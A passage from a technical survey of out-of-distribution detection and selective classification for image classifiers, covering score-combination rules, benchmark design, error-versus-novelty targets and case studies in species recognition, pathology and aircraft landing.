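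3. The selector has to accept a fixed amount of ID probability, and the bracket is the price per unit. The cheapest way is to accept pictures in order of increasing price until the amount is reached.

Multiplying the bracket by $\text{tpr}_{\min}/(1-\alpha)$ leaves the order unchanged and gives the score

$$u(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\, \text{tpr}_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\, g(x)$$

The system rejects a picture when $u(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. This score runs in the opposite direction to the detection score $s(x)$, since a high $u(x)$ means the label is risky. If many pictures score exactly $\lambda$, the selector may have to accept some of them at random to meet the target.

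With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\text{tpr}_{\min} = 0.95$, the weight on $g$ is 0.95. The likelihood ratios in the next table are invented, and the first three values of $r$ are one minus the MSPs from earlier.

| Picture | $r$ | $g$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Cat or dog | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Raccoon | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Fox-like dog in fog | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

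A threshold of 0.4 accepts only the clear cat. The system rejects the second picture because its label is doubtful, the raccoon because it is probably unknown, and the foggy dog because both problems are moderately likely.

Franc and colleagues count it as an advantage that the SCOD risk does not depend on the share of OOD pictures, which is usually unknown and may change. The example has a risk of 0.24 with 500 OOD pictures and with 50. But a builder who wants to minimise total losses needs that share to choose $\alpha$. If a share $\pi$ of all pictures is OOD, and accepting one costs $c_O$ times as much as mislabelling a known picture, the right weight on $g$ is

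$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, c_O$$

A weight of 0.95 suits a system that receives nearly as many OOD pictures as ID ones, if both errors are equally bad. If 500 of every 10,000 pictures are OOD, the same weight implies that accepting an OOD picture is 18 times as bad as mislabelling an ID one. If 50 are OOD, it implies 189 times. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 is therefore not neutral for most systems, although it looks that way.

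### Estimating the two quantities

The rule is exact only if $r$ and $g$ are exact. One minus the MSP is a natural estimate of $r$. The likelihood ratio $g$ is harder to estimate because it depends on OOD images that the builder may never have seen.

Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), by Xia and Bouganis, doesn't estimate the ratio. It adjusts a softmax score $S_1$, such as MSP, with a second score $S_2$ computed from the features:

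$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + \exp(-b\,(S_2 - a))\right)$$

Here $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$, which is 1 for MSP. The method sets $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on ID pictures, so it needs no OOD data. When $S_2$ equals $\mu$, the second factor is 1.05 and the score behaves like MSP. At three standard deviations below the mean the factor is 2, and at five it is 8.4.

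This protects the ranking of known pictures, but it makes very confident errors hard to reject. Suppose the raccoon's $S_2$ lies five standard deviations below the mean. Its SIRC score is $-0.01 \times 8.4 = -0.08$. The ambiguous cat-or-dog picture, with an average $S_2$, gets $-0.48 \times 1.05 = -0.50$, so a threshold that accepts it also accepts the raccoon. Theorem 2 instead adds the two kinds of evidence, so strong evidence of an unknown class can outweigh any confidence in the label.

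On the ResNet-50s in the table above, SIRC with MSP and nearest neighbours still reached 0.904 on the classifier's mistakes and raised the OOD average from 0.915 to 0.930. Its score on the near-OOD dataset stayed at 0.856. SIRC is also fairly safe, because when the second score was useless on some dataset, its result stayed close to MSP's, whereas ViM could do much worse.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same kind of rule as Theorem 2 from a slightly different problem, in which the builder limits the share of all pictures that the system may reject. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting an ID picture and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an OOD one, with $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ left for a wrong label on an accepted ID picture. Their black-box estimator plugs existing scores into the rule and rejects a picture when

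$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})(1 - \text{MSP}) + \frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{ood}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The score $s_{\text{ood}}$ stands in for $p_I(x)/p_O(x)$, the reciprocal of $g$. Any OOD score can serve here, but few were designed to estimate a ratio, so the sum may give one term far too much weight. A second, loss-based estimator learns the ratio from ID images and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images.

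POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, also learns from such a mixture. If a share $\pi_O$ of the mixture is OOD, its density is $p_U = \pi_O\, p_O + (1-\pi_O)\, p_I$. Dividing by $p_I$ and rearranging gives

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\pi_O}\left(\frac{p_U(x)}{p_I(x)} - (1 - \pi_O)\right)$$

The second module therefore only has to distinguish mixture pictures from ID pictures. If the two sets are equally large and the module assigns a picture a 2/3 probability of coming from the mixture, then $p_U/p_I$ is 2. With $\pi_O = 0.5$, the likelihood ratio is $(2 - 0.5)/0.5 = 3$.

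An ordinary yes-or-no output does not quite fit this task. Even the most typical cat could have come from the mixture, half of which is ID, so with these numbers the correct probability that it came from the ID set never exceeds 2/3. POSCOD uses a corrected sigmoid with an extra learned constant $a$:

$$p(\text{ID set} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + |a| + \exp(\theta^\top [\phi(x); 1])}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector and $\theta$ contains the learned weights. The constant caps the probability, and the builder can also recover $\pi_O$ from it, so $\pi_O$ need not be known beforehand. Franc and colleagues prove that this form is exact if ID and OOD features follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The builder then uses ID images to set $\lambda$ to reach the desired $\text{tpr}_{\min}$.

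### Results along the risk-coverage curve

A comparison at a single threshold can favour one method by accident, so most of these studies use a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of pictures that the system accepts, and risk is the average loss on those pictures. Suppose five pictures, sorted from most to least trusted, are right, right, wrong, right and OOD. As the system accepts them in that order, its error rate is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The average of these rates, about 0.20, approximates the area under the curve, where lower is better.

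Narasimhan and colleagues computed this area for an ImageNet classifier without OOD training data. They weighted accepting an OOD image three times as heavily as mislabeling a known image. Both SIRC and the black-box estimator used ViM's residual as the second score.

| Method | Places | CelebA | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC | 0.211 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
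| Black-box estimator | 0.191 | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.378 |

The estimator was best on five of eight OOD datasets but worse than plain MSP on the other three. With the size of the feature vector in place of the residual, it was worse than MSP on all eight, although the same choice had worked well with CIFAR-100. SIRC's gains and losses are both smaller. The loss-based estimator did best on five of seven datasets when its mixture contained OOD pictures from the test source, even if they made up only 10% of it. When the sources differed, the black-box versions were often better.

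Franc and colleagues used a related curve, which plots the SCOD risk against the share of ID pictures accepted. The next table gives the area under this curve in per cent, with ImageNet as ID and $\alpha = 0.5$. The first two OOD datasets are near-OOD.

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.4 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| ASH | 19.0 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
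| SIRC, MSP and residual | 17.5 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC, MSP and learned ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| POSCOD | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The learned ratio alone is worse than MSP on four of the five datasets, but adding it to one minus the MSP cuts MSP's area by about half. This strongly supports the claim that the system needs both kinds of evidence. Combining the same two scores with SIRC helps much less.

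Much of POSCOD's lead comes from its training mixture, half of which was OOD pictures from the test sources. Franc and colleagues also tried smaller shares. With 10% OOD pictures, the area on SSB-hard was 17.2, hardly better than MSP's, while on iNaturalist it was still 4.5. Even these figures may overstate POSCOD's performance, because the results for a half-OOD mixture match those listed elsewhere in the paper for weights tuned on the test pictures. In the worked example only 5% or 0.5% of pictures are OOD, and Franc and colleagues expect POSCOD to fail when the share is close to zero.

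POSCOD is not always the best method on smaller datasets either, although Franc and colleagues describe it as consistently better. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its area was 8.9, worse than 6.7 for MSP and 5.4 for nearest neighbours.

Adding scores is also a poor idea when the second one is not a likelihood ratio. On SSB-hard, the sum of one minus the MSP and the weighted residual had an area of 27.5, compared with 17.5 for SIRC with the same scores. The theorem that a sum is optimal applies to exact values of $r$ and $g$, not to any two scores.

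Which method works best can also depend on the relative importance of the two errors. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of OOD pictures and the penalty for accepting them. MSP was best when mistakes on known pictures dominated, but SIRC overtook it as OOD pictures became more common or the penalty grew. Energy and ViM beat MSP on far-OOD data when OOD pictures were common, but never on the group closer to ImageNet.

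### A separate threshold for each module

The builder can also leave the scores apart and set a threshold for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a picture only if it passes both tests:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

The score $s_{\text{OOD}}$ should be high for images of the kind the classifier was trained on, and $s_{\text{ID}}$ should be high when the predicted label is correct. In the experiments, $s_{\text{ID}}$ is always the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and $s_{\text{OOD}}$ comes from one of many post-hoc detectors.

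They propose two metrics for such pairs, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where "DS" stands for double scoring. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Precision is the share of accepted pictures that are ID and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of ID pictures that are accepted and correctly labelled. In the example with 500 OOD pictures, the system accepts 9,225 pictures, of which 8,303 are ID and correctly labelled. Precision is therefore 8,303/9,225, or 0.900, recall is 8,303/9,500, or 0.874, and F1 is 0.887. DS-AURC is the area under a risk-coverage curve whose coverage counts only ID pictures. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so the metric uses the pair with the lowest risk.

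Both metrics use thresholds chosen on the test data, so a pair can never score worse than either of its members alone. A small gain may therefore come from having a second threshold to tune. The table gives areas for MSP alone and for MSP with the partner that did best in each column, which was also chosen on the test data.

| Classifier and OOD group | MSP alone | Best pair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
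| CIFAR-100, near | 0.203 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet, far | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

The second score helps with far-OOD pictures but does little for near-OOD ones. F1 on CIFAR-100 follows the same pattern, with the best pair raising it from 0.570 to 0.592 on far-OOD data but only from 0.674 to 0.677 on near-OOD data. Better training helped more with near-OOD pictures than the second score did. SURE+, a training recipe from the same paper, uses stronger augmentation and averages the network's weights over training. With it, MSP alone reached an area of 0.173 on CIFAR-100.

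Li and colleagues also ran one test with thresholds fixed in advance. They chose the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then applied them with handwritten digits as the OOD data. The last column shows what the best thresholds for the digits would have achieved.

| Scores | F1 when choosing | F1 on digits | Best possible on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.272 |
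| ReAct | 0.317 | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.332 | 0.260 | 0.319 |

The pair still outperformed MSP alone by about one percentage point, but it fell almost six points short of its best score, while MSP fell three points short of its own. The pair's best MSP threshold dropped from 0.927 to 0.371 when the OOD images changed. A second threshold is another setting the builder can get wrong, and Li and colleagues call threshold selection underexplored.

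### A rectangle or a slanted line

On a plot of $r$ against $g$, two separate thresholds accept the pictures inside a rectangle, while the rule in Theorem 2 accepts those below a slanted line. With limits of 0.4 on both $r$ and $g$, the rectangle accepts the fox-like dog in fog, which has 0.25 on each. The line rejects it because its two moderate risks add up to too much. Tighter limits would exclude this picture, but they would also exclude pictures with slightly more of one risk and none of the other.

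The rectangle does not maximise F1 either. F1 is highest when the system accepts every picture whose chance of being both known and correctly labelled exceeds a certain value. In terms of $r$ and $g$, the boundary of the accepted region is again a slanted line, although its slope generally differs from the theorem's.

The rectangle, however, has the practical advantage of using only the order of each score, so it doesn't matter whether the OOD score runs from 0 to 1 or from −500 to 0. A sum requires a common scale, and the residual failed for lack of one. Two thresholds are a reasonable choice for a builder with ordinary post-hoc scores and a few OOD pictures for tuning. If the builder has no OOD pictures, SIRC is safer. A builder with a large recording from actual use that contains plenty of OOD pictures can estimate the ratio and use the line.

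### What follows a rejection

Rejecting a picture only helps if the system then handles it sensibly. Narasimhan and colleagues mention passing hard pictures to an expert, such as a human labeller. The system could also ask for another picture or use a safe default, as when a sorting machine sends an item to a bin for unsorted goods. How strict the threshold should be depends on how much time, money or effort this step takes.

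Let a wrong label on a known picture cost 1, an accepted OOD picture $c_O$ and any rejection $d$. The probability that a picture is OOD is

$$q(x) = \frac{\pi\, g(x)}{1 - \pi + \pi\, g(x)}$$

and the system should reject the picture when

$$(1 - q(x))\, r(x) + q(x)\, c_O > d$$

If there are no OOD pictures, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. For a picture with $r = 0.05$, $g = 4$ and $c_O = 1$, if 500 of 10,000 pictures are OOD, $q$ is 0.17 and the expected loss from accepting is 0.22. If only 50 are OOD, $q$ is 0.02 and the expected loss is 0.07. If a human review costs 0.1, the system should reject the picture in the first case and accept it in the second. If the only alternative is stopping a production line, at a cost of 0.3, it should accept the picture in both cases.

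**Human review** also has limited capacity. With the 95% rule, the example produces 775 rejections when 500 pictures are OOD. With 2,000 OOD pictures, it produces 1,600, which may be more than the reviewers can handle. Narasimhan and colleagues' version of the problem caps the workload by limiting total rejections, but the system then has to accept more OOD pictures when they become common. A builder with a fixed team of reviewers needs a plan for a surge like this, such as a safe default for pictures that nobody has time to check.

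**Asking for another picture** takes little effort and often solves the problem if the first was blurred or badly framed. It doesn't help if the object is outside the classifier's classes, such as a fox shown to a dog classifier, and it gives the detector another opportunity to accept that object by mistake. If the two attempts were independent, a detector that accepts 40% of OOD pictures would accept 64% of unknown objects within two attempts. In practice the attempts resemble each other, so the increase is smaller, but a system that allows retries still needs a stricter threshold.

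A safe default may have minor consequences, as with the sorting machine, or serious ones, as when a vehicle brakes on a motorway. Minor consequences justify a strict threshold. If the default is itself dangerous, a strict threshold may do more harm than the errors it prevents.

The two scores can also help to choose between these actions. A high $r$ with a low $g$ suggests a known object that is hard to recognise, so the system could ask for a clearer picture or show a reviewer the two most likely labels. A high $g$ suggests an unknown object. Those labels would mislead the reviewer, so it is better to send the picture without a label and keep it as a possible example of a new class.

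## Testing the classifier and the detector as one system

After choosing a classifier, a score, a threshold and a response to rejections, the builder needs to test the whole pipeline on pictures that influenced none of these choices. The test also needs a rule for which pictures the detector should reject, and researchers disagree about that rule.

### Separate pictures for choosing and for testing

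Earlier researchers often tuned their detectors on the test pictures themselves, which made the results too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 to prevent this. The ID validation and test pictures don't overlap, and the OOD validation pictures show different classes from the OOD test pictures. Only the validation pictures may influence a detector's settings. For ImageNet, the division is:

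| Use | Pictures |
|---|---|
| ID validation | 5,000 from ImageNet's own validation set |
| ID test | The other 45,000 |
| OOD validation | 1,763 from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs |
| Near-OOD test | SSB-hard (49,000 pictures of 980 classes) and NINCO (5,879 pictures chosen by hand) |
| Far-OOD test | iNaturalist, Textures and the rest of OpenImage-O |

OOD test sets sometimes include images of known classes by mistake, so correct acceptances count as errors. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures of objects and 1,305 of scenery for this reason. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, cleaning 11 older OOD datasets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, which eliminated nearly half of the apparent misses without any change to the detectors.

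Visible artefacts can also make a test too easy, so Zhang and colleagues left out two popular sets of resized pictures that contained them. Each of their near-OOD groups includes a dataset from the same source as the ID pictures. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection, so a detector can't tell them apart by picture quality alone.

Two sets of pictures can be related even when they have no classes in common. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.811 for the maximum logit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the training outliers, which resembled one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD pictures, outlier exposure scored 0.814, slightly below nearest neighbours at 0.824. The ImageNet benchmark has a milder form of the same problem, because its validation and test pictures both include some from OpenImage-O.

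A builder can adapt the protocol as follows.

1. Divide the ID pictures into training, validation and test sets, and keep all pictures of the same object or place in one set.
2. Collect OOD pictures from several sources and reserve at least one whole source for the final test.
3. Sort the OOD test pictures into near and far groups and report the results separately.
4. Choose the detector, its settings and the threshold on the validation pictures, then freeze them.
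5. Run the test once and report how many pictures of each kind the frozen threshold accepts.

The last step matters because FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID test pictures. A deployed system has only the threshold from validation, which may accept 92% or 97% of new ID pictures. If the builder trained the classifier, repeating the training is also worthwhile. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the far-OOD AUROC of ASH had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, more than the difference between many published methods.

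### No detector wins everywhere

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best on every benchmark. The table shows AUROCs for six post-hoc detectors, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
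| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of the six detectors on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbours method is the best on near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-10 but the worst for ImageNet. The gains are again smaller on near-OOD pictures. On ImageNet, ASH improves on MSP by two percentage points for near-OOD pictures and ten for far-OOD ones.

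These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and which detector does best in 2026 depends on the network and the test. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the same ImageNet benchmark for Swin-T, a small transformer. Its new score, VNS, had the lowest average FPR95, at 39.2%, compared with 43.5% for a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance, 57.9% for MSP and 94.8% for ASH. The Mahalanobis variant did better than VNS on iNaturalist, and nearest neighbours did better on textures. VNS still had an FPR95 of 70.0% on SSB-hard.

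The results in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also favour the Mahalanobis family. For every network tested, one of these distances was the best of the 21 detectors or within 2.3 percentage points of the best. The detectors that reshape activations or weights did worst as a group. A builder with a recent network should therefore shortlist a Mahalanobis-type distance, even though the plain version did poorly on older ImageNet tests.

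### Adding shifted pictures of known classes

Ordinary benchmarks contain only clean in-distribution pictures and pictures of new classes. Full-spectrum testing adds covariate-shifted pictures of the known classes, such as a dog in fog, and requires the detector to accept them. Zhang and colleagues used three sources for these: 10,000 ImageNet pictures with blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings; and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs.

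Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC dropped by more than ten percentage points. With a ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD pictures and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD ones. MOS, which trains the classifier with groups of related classes, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. Training with AugMix, which combines several random alterations of each picture, also helped. It raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a score based on stored features, from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result in the comparison.

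The best detectors in this test differ from the best in the standard test. Guglielmo and Masana found in 2026 that, on ImageNet and ImageNet-200, ASH-S did best among methods that edit activations, and their own method, RAS, was about as good as the others.

Zhang and colleagues say the detector should accept shifted pictures because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog an unknown object, and because rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it. But the classifier often fails to recognise such pictures. The ResNet-50 labelled 76.2% of the ordinary ID pictures correctly, but only 54.4% of the ordinary and shifted pictures combined. It therefore mislabelled almost half the pictures that the detector was supposed to accept, and a detector that rejected exactly the mislabelled ones would do badly in the test.

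### Unfamiliar pictures or wrong labels?

Other researchers want the detector to reject the same shifted pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats corrupted ImageNet pictures and ImageNet-R as OOD. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does the same with shifted pictures from OpenOOD, arguing that the network may be unreliable on them.

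A detector could get a perfect AUROC in both kinds of test, but only by giving ordinary ID pictures the highest scores, shifted pictures lower ones and new classes the lowest. The pipeline, however, has one acceptance threshold, so it must either accept or reject the shifted pictures.

Guérin and colleagues argue that neither side is right, because the purpose of the detector is to stop wrong labels. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

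$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \text{true label of } x\}$$

An input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the classifier labels it incorrectly. The ideal detector accepts a foggy image of a dog if the classifier labels it a dog and rejects it if the classifier labels it a cat.

Their brightened CIFAR-10 pictures from the first section show why this target is easier to define. At the mildest level of brightening, accuracy was still 80.4%. If that level counted as OOD, a perfect OOD detector would discard 8,040 correct predictions for every 10,000 pictures to remove 1,960 errors. If it counted as ID, the detector would accept all 1,960 errors. An OMS test avoids this choice because anyone with the true labels can check which pictures the classifier got wrong.

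The various tests make different demands on the detector:

| Pictures | Standard OOD test | Shifted pictures count as OOD | Full-spectrum test | OMS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct label | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary, wrong label | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Shifted, correct label | Not included | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Shifted, wrong label | Not included | Reject | Accept | Reject |
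| New class | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured how much the difference matters, using the same 54 tests as for their box monitor. These tests combine 27 pairs of ID and OOD datasets with two architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet. A third of the tests involve new classes, a third covariate shifts, and a third adversarial attacks.

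They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known ID and OOD labels as its output. In the 18 tests with new classes, its median recall of the classifier's errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these tests. All the missed errors were mistakes on ID pictures, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. With covariate shifts and attacks, recall was even lower, and the detector also rejected many correct labels.

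The figure of 7% depends on the mixture of pictures in the test. If a test has $N_I$ ID pictures and $N_O$ pictures of new classes, and the classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the ID ones, a perfect OOD detector has a recall of

$$\frac{N_O}{N_O + e\,N_I}$$

If a detector flags every OOD picture and no others, its recall is the number of OOD pictures divided by the number that are either OOD or misclassified. With equal numbers of OOD and known-class pictures and a classifier error rate of 5%, recall is 0.95. In the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, 500 are OOD. If the classifier mislabels 8% of the other 9,500, recall is 500/1,260, or 0.40. With only 50 OOD pictures among the 10,000, it is 0.06. Benchmarks usually contain far more OOD pictures than a system would meet in use, so they greatly understate the share of errors that come from known classes.

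Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, MSP, energy, and ReAct combined with each of the last two. The monitors ranked differently on detecting OOD pictures than on detecting errors. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in OOD detection. The advantage of adding ReAct was also clearer for error detection. For scores that need a threshold, they used the threshold with the best F1, so the comparison shows the monitors at their best rather than with thresholds fixed in advance.

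### Accepting shifted pictures that the classifier gets right

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), start from the dispute about shifted pictures and arrive at almost the same target. In their model-specific framework, the detector should accept the pictures that the given classifier labels correctly and reject all others. Whether it should accept a particular drawing of a dog therefore depends on the classifier.

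One study compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a CLIP network of similar architecture, trained on a much more varied collection of pictures and text. The threshold for maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted 95% of ordinary in-distribution (ID) pictures.

| Shifted pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP accuracy | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
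| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong. On the other three sets, rejecting every shifted picture discards many correct labels, while accepting them all lets through many errors. On ImageNet-R, MSP accepts 92.3% of the pictures with CLIP, more than with the ResNet-50. This is partly an improvement, because CLIP also labels far more of them correctly, though it seems worse if the target is to reject all shifted pictures.

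Averly and Chao report results separately for ID pictures that the classifier mislabels, shifted pictures and new classes. They tested five scores (MSP, maximum logit, energy, GradNorm and ViM) on several classifiers. MSP was best at finding mislabelled ID pictures on every classifier, and generally best at separating right from wrong labels on shifted pictures. No score was consistently best for new classes. More accurate classifiers usually made all three tasks easier. There were exceptions with GradNorm and with a network trained using TorchVision's newer recipe, as the results on training recipes would suggest.

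Under this framework, Averly and Chao also set the threshold differently, accepting 95% of *correctly labelled* ID pictures instead of 95% of all ID pictures. Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 validation pictures correctly. The usual rule rejects the 50 pictures with the lowest scores. If the classifier mislabelled 40 of those, the rule rejects only ten correctly labelled pictures. The new rule allows 38 to be rejected, so the threshold can be stricter. For all five scores, this reduced the share of new-class pictures accepted. MSP improved the most, reaching about the same level as the more elaborate scores. The system also rejects more ID pictures, but the classifier had mislabelled most of the additional ones.

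### When novelty matters in itself

If a pipeline only has to return a correct label or none, its tests should mainly measure how well it detects wrong labels. Testing how well it detects novel inputs is also worthwhile, for two reasons.

An OMS test doesn't show whether the system can tell a picture of an unknown class from a blurred picture of a known one, because rejecting either can count as correct. As the previous section explained, the two may need different responses. For example, a biologist may want to know about a species that a wildlife app's database lacks.

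Test labels also show only the errors that occur in the test. If a classifier labels every lightly fogged test picture correctly, an OMS test penalises a detector for rejecting fog. But the next winter may bring thicker fog, in which the classifier fails. A detector that responds to unfamiliar conditions might give a warning before anyone has labelled examples of the failure, but it may also reject many pictures that the classifier handles well.

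If the results list acceptance rates separately for the five kinds of picture in the table above, readers can calculate the score for whichever target suits their application. Tests on more realistic tasks show how much information a single score can leave out.

### Species recognition

Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (*COOD*, 2024) combined 19 scores with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The scores included MSP, several nearest-neighbour distances and a measure of how far apart two predicted species are in the biological classification. One of the systems they tested identifies 972 species and other groups of vertebrates found in Norway, with 86.3% accuracy.

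The threshold was set so that the detector rejected only 1% of correctly labelled pictures, compared with the usual 5%.

| Pictures | Rejected by COOD | Rejected by MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Known species, correct label | 1% | 1% |
| Known species, confident and badly wrong label | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Known species, other wrong label | 36.3% | 35.3% |
| Vertebrates not found in Norway (near) | 65.7% | 28.7% |
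| Other Norwegian organisms (mid) | 91.3% | 57.7% |
| Objects from ImageNet (far) | 94.6% | 55.3% |

The combined score is much better than MSP on all three groups of unknown pictures, but it still misses a third of the foreign vertebrates, which are the unknowns most likely to interest a biologist. That figure comes from only 230 pictures, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. The forest had also trained on other pictures from the same OOD collections, so the results are probably better than they would be for a new source.

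Suppose the app receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show vertebrates new to Norway. At these rates, it rejects about 66 of those 100, along with about 85 correctly labelled and 340 mislabelled pictures of known species. A biologist searching the rejections for new species would find one in about every seven or eight pictures. Hogeweg and colleagues therefore also trained a version that sorts pictures into categories, including unknown objects and likely mistakes, so that an app can respond differently to each.

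On a simpler system that sorts organisms into eight broad groups, the share of OOD pictures detected also varied from 78.0% to 87.4%, depending on whether known pictures that the classifier mislabelled counted as ones to accept, ones to reject or neither. In one comparison, a forest trained to accept them detected 87.4% of OOD pictures and 7.6% of the classifier's mistakes, while a forest trained to reject them detected 86.5% and 27.4%. The second forest caught more than three times as many mistakes, but an ordinary OOD benchmark would have shown only its slightly lower OOD detection.

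### Pathology slides

A classifier of tissue slides may encounter unfamiliar diseases that closely resemble its known classes. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 41 detectors on more than 14,700 slides from five collections. The known classes were the two most common types of lung cancer.

The researchers' own detector, ZIO, uses a pretrained network that converts both slides and text into vectors. It does not use the classifier. For each known cancer, ZIO averages a vector computed from written descriptions with one computed from a single example slide. A new slide's score is the highest cosine similarity between its vector and any of these averages. The other detectors use a ResNet-18 trained on vectors from the same pretrained network.

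| OOD slides | Outlier exposure | Mahalanobis | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer | 0.801 | 0.949 | 0.989 |
| Breast cancer | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.955 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.836 | 0.911 | 0.966 |
| Lung, non-cancerous findings | 0.752 | 0.723 | 0.976 |
| Lung, non-cancerous changes resembling cancer | 0.818 | 0.744 | 0.973 |
| Lung, rare cancers | 0.694 | 0.797 | 0.870 |

The Mahalanobis distance does well on cancers from other organs, but its AUROC falls by 11 to 23 percentage points on other conditions in the lung. A hospital that tested it only on slides from other organs would have greatly overestimated its performance on the cases most likely to reach a lung-cancer classifier. Rare lung cancers were also the hardest of the three lung groups for ZIO.

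The size of ZIO's lead is less certain. To use detectors designed for ResNets, Kahya and colleagues reshaped each slide's vector into an image one pixel high and passed it through a network built for photographs, which may have weakened the other methods. In the three lung tests, the known and unknown slides also came from different collections, so ZIO may have benefited from differences in preparation or scanning as well as in disease. A stricter test would use known and unknown lung diseases from the same collection. The study measured how well the detectors separated known from unknown diseases, but not how many wrong diagnoses each would have stopped.

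### Aircraft landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, counted errors directly. Their network is an object detector rather than a classifier, and it has to draw a box around the runway in a picture taken during landing. The pictures were synthetic, and the 2,212 test pictures showed 79 runways not seen in training. Dario and colleagues also split the training and validation pictures by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have made validation too easy.

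They placed three monitors in series:

- A flight monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range for a landing.
- An image monitor rejects pictures with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. It doesn't use the network at all.
- A model monitor applies the box method from the section on features to the network's logits, using only correct detections from training.

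Without monitors, the network made errors on 20.2% of the pictures. Together, the three monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all pictures even though the network had handled them correctly. The next table shows the effect on the remaining pictures.

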